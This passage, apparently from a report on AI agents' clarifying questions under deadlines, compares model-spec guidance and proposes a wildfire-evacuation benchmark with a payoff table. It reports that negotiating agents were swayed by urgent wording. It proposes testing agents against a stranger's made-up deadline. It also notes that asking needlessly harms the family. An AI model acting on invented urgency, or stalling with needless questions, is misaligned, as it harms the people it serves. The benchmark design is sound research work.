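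The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on what a model can infer from evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. Under another part of the update, models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These two aims can conflict. An agent may infer from last year's messages that the family will probably want to load the horses, and acting on that inference saves time, but the family then hasn't made the choice.

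Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should ask when a request is really ambiguous but avoid needless check-ins. The constitution's warning about invented crises is most relevant to urgency, because a few urgent words strongly affected the negotiating agents.

Broad principles leave the hard cases to examples, and the examples may be too easy. In the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. A more useful example would have two users send the same message, with the same amount of time left, but want opposite things. The model couldn't get both right by reading the message more carefully, so it would have to find other evidence, ask, or give advice that works for either user.

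### A test of all three at once

Each of these experiments leaves out part of the wildfire family's situation. Chen and colleagues' models faced conflicts between values, but they had no deadline and couldn't ask questions. Pu and colleagues' agents could ask only about task details, and they had no deadline either. Sehgal and colleagues' negotiators had a real deadline but couldn't ask anyone what mattered.

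A combined test could use the fire scenario. The agent isn't told how a simulated family ranks saving its horses against its own safety. It can ask, act on a guess, or get the children into the truck while it waits for an answer. A clock runs in real time, and the time the agent spends reasoning counts. The fire is slow in half the runs and fast in the rest. In half of the slow runs and half of the fast ones, the family's messages show that a sister has already collected the horses, so the ranking no longer matters.

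With the losses, reply times and error rate from the first fire example, and a family that stands still while it waits, one question about the horses would have these net values:

| | Slow fire | Fast fire |
|---|---|---|
| Horses still in the field | +1.76 | −2.14 |
| Horses already safe | −1.30 | −5.20 |

An agent that always asks would average −1.72, one that never asks would score 0, and the best agent, which would ask only in the top left case, would average +0.44. A benchmark that only counted questions would rank the agent that always asks first, although it does the most harm.

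The researchers should repeat every case with and without urgent wording, and with the clock visible throughout or mentioned only once. The agent's decision to ask should depend on the time left, not the wording. They should also run some cases in which a stranger sends a message with a made-up deadline, to see whether the agent checks it.

Half of the simulated families should put their horses first and half their own safety, and their messages should not reveal which. Otherwise, a model whose default advice happens to suit most of the families would appear to understand them. Separate runs should give the agent the family's ranking at the start. If the agent still gives the wrong advice, it is failing to use the ranking, and asking more questions won't help.

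Finally, someone has to read the questions and count only those about how much danger the family would accept for the horses, not factual questions or permission requests. The researchers should also try the test on real people with a harmless deadline, such as packing for a train, because a simulated family always understands the question and never has trouble using the phone.
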